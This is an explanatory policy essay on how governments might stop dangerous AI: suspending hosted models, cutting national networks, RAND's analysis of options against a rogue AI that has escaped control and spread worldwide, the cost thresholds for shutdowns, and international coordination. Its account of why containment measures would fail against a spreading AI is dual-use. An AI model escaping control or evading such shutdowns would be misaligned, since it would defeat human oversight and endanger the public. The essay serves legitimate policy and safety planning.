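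None of these commitments lets the government or an auditor recall a model. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw could tell the company, which would then decide what to do. This could change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

Yet the United States, not the EU, stopped two models in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order under export-control law that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

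One government therefore stopped a hosted model for the whole world within about a day, which is more than premise 5 allows. But it used a law written for another purpose and gave the company no explanation. The European procedure gives a developer more chance to reply and is probably slower. Neither government could have retrieved an open-weight model from people who had downloaded it.

### When a country cuts itself off

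If a harmful program is running on computers all over a country, an order to its developer may achieve little, so the government might consider cutting the network. British ministers can direct the communications regulator to have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security. Under a law that predates the internet, an American president can close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war.

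On 8 January 2026, during large protests, Iran's authorities cut almost all of the country's internet connections to the outside world, and traffic fell to about 1% of normal. They began to restore wider access, still heavily filtered, about 20 days later. Iran's communications minister put the cost at about $36 million a day, and the monitoring group NetBlocks put it at a little over $37 million. At either rate, the total for the whole period comes to roughly $700 million. Both daily figures are rough estimates of lost business, and the protests would have closed some businesses anyway.

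Iran had spent more than a decade building a domestic network that could run without the rest of the internet. This network was also disrupted at first, but it allowed banks, state media and some Iranian apps to operate. A minority of people stayed online through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam.

A shutdown like this would contain software imperfectly. A program already inside the country could keep spreading across the domestic network and could get out through the satellite terminals. The domestic network also reduced the losses from the shutdown, so a country without one should expect to lose more. The Iranian authorities were suppressing protests, not trying to contain a technology, and the blackout made it harder for the world to learn that security forces were killing protesters. Any government that prepares to disconnect its citizens in an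 emergency acquires a tool that it or a successor could use in the same way.

### Shutting down the whole internet

The most detailed study of worldwide options is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. He considers three options.

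One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with strong pulses and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The computers might still survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

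Shutting down the internet is the second option, and Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

| Method | Main obstacle | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest network companies from directing traffic | The government would need control of most of them at once, and many are foreign | Traffic on routes through smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run its main servers, three of them outside the United States | Most lookups for about a day, and any software that uses numerical addresses |
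| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables | Traffic on satellites, private cables and links within countries |

He considers the directory the easiest target, since the three foreign organisations are in allied countries. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI might barely need it. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would only slow the AI down.

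Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause "massive economic harm" and serious harm to people, because industrial controls, finance and public safety all rely on the internet, but he does not estimate how much. Even a successful shutdown would only confine the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

The third option is to release other software against the AI. Some programs might use up the computing power it needs, and others might find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built such programs, and they might escape control themselves. If their designers restrained them enough to be safe, they might be too weak to stop the AI. But they could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

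Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan together before a crisis. His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better when the authorities know where the AI is running.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

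Even a government that could shut down a network would have to decide whether to do it. The more essential the network, the more a shutdown costs and the later anyone will order it. A simple comparison shows why. Stopping is worthwhile only if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of disaster if nobody acts, L is the loss that a shutdown would avoid, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Officials should therefore act once p exceeds C / L.

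Suppose shutting down a network for a week would prevent a disaster that would cost a country $500 billion. When the network is mostly a convenience, the shutdown costs $2 billion, so it is worth ordering once the probability of disaster passes 0.4%. Ten years later, hospitals, shops and water companies cannot work without the network. The same shutdown now costs $50 billion, so it is worth ordering only once the probability passes 10%.

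Now suppose the threat is real. Officials first put its probability at 0.1%, and their estimate doubles every hour as evidence comes in. They would order the cheap shutdown after two hours and the expensive one after seven. If the number of copies of the harmful program also doubles every hour, there would be 32 times as many at hour seven as at hour two. Waiting may also make the expensive shutdown less effective. If it would now prevent only half the loss, officials would wait until their estimate passed 20%, in the eighth hour.

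The argument has a weakness, because a country that relies more on its network may also lose more in a disaster. If the avoidable loss in the example had risen 25-fold, as the cost of the shutdown did, officials would still act at 0.4%. So the dilemma arises only when the cost of stopping grows faster than the loss it avoids. This is likely if the danger lies outside the network, as it would if an AI were helping somebody make a pathogen, but less likely if the danger is the collapse of the network itself.

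If officials order a shutdown whenever the probability of disaster is 0.4%, about 249 out of 250 shutdowns will be false alarms. Each decision may still be correct, but the public will see the closed shops and not the disaster that might have happened. Officials who expect to be blamed will probably wait longer than the formula recommends.

Governments can act earlier if they make C smaller. Suspending one hosted model is far less disruptive than closing a network, because customers can use another model. Cornelißen advises developers to write software that can switch models with a change of setting, which would reduce the disruption further. Stock exchanges can stop trading automatically because a 15-minute halt does little harm, and the Pentagon made removing Claude manageable by allowing months for it. A government could start by disconnecting one data centre or one service, and go further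 only if evidence of danger grew.

### How countries coordinate on disease and finance

A shutdown in one country achieves little if the same program keeps running next door. Governments already cooperate on other dangers that cross borders, but the bodies they have set up for this have little power to command:

| | International Health Regulations | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly every country | Authorities from 24 countries and the EU, plus international bodies |
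| Duty to report | Within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency | No equivalent emergency duty |
| Who declares an emergency | The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Nobody |
| What it can do | Issue recommendations | Set standards and have members review one another |

Countries are legally required to report disease, but the WHO cannot punish those that don't, or make countries follow its advice. It declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its advisers had failed to agree on whether to do so. It recommended against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway.

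Reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Such bans give the next country that finds a dangerous variant a reason not to report it.

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. It has no legal power over its members, but it identifies the roughly 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Regulators from the main countries where each bank operates then plan together for its collapse. When Credit Suisse, one of those banks, was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the prepared plan and arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy the bank. The preparation had at least given the Swiss a workable alternative to the sale, and foreign regulators already knew whom to call.

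### What an equivalent for AI would need

An emergency arrangement for AI would need an agreed description of the events that countries must report and a way to check the reports. The EU has the beginnings of both. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and by September its cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each country would also need an official who could be reached at any hour, with the legal power to suspend a model or disconnect a data centre. Given South Africa's experience, it would be sensible to promise that nobody will punish a country or company merely for reporting.

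Which countries need to take part depends on what the arrangement is meant to stop. A small group like the Financial Stability Board could handle hosted models, since most of the companies and data centres are in a few countries. Open-weight models can run anywhere with suitable computers, so stopping one would require nearly every country to cooperate, as disease control does.

Several groups have proposed parts of such a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people, recommends early warning of dangerous abilities, incident reporting and plans for communicating in a crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international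 response. A country that wrongly blamed a rival for a runaway AI might start a conflict when it needed that rival's help.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go much further and want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later to use it to halt the development of the most advanced models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe if development continues on its present course. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human, which also demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

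An off switch may not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki's reasons include that an AI may be running in many places, that people may depend on it too much to turn it off, and that they may not notice the danger in time. An attacker who gained control of the switch could also stop every hospital and power company that relied on AI, which might cause the kind of common-mode failure the switch was meant to prevent.

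The political objections are at least as serious. In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 types of legal and policy measure against catastrophic harm from AI. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the specialists doubted whether most were feasible or desirable, and that their doubts grew over three rounds of questions. The study predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

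The American government's position is a larger obstacle. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States had also left the WHO a month earlier. An emergency arrangement without the United States would have no authority over most of the leading AI companies.

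A narrower agreement might still be possible. The United States could keep every decision about its own companies and agree only to warn other governments, share evidence and name a contact. This could help several governments suspend the same model on the same day, though it would not let anyone order a worldwide shutdown. The agreement would cover Chinese models only if China took part, and the United States and China would each have to believe that the other was not using a false alarm to get ahead.
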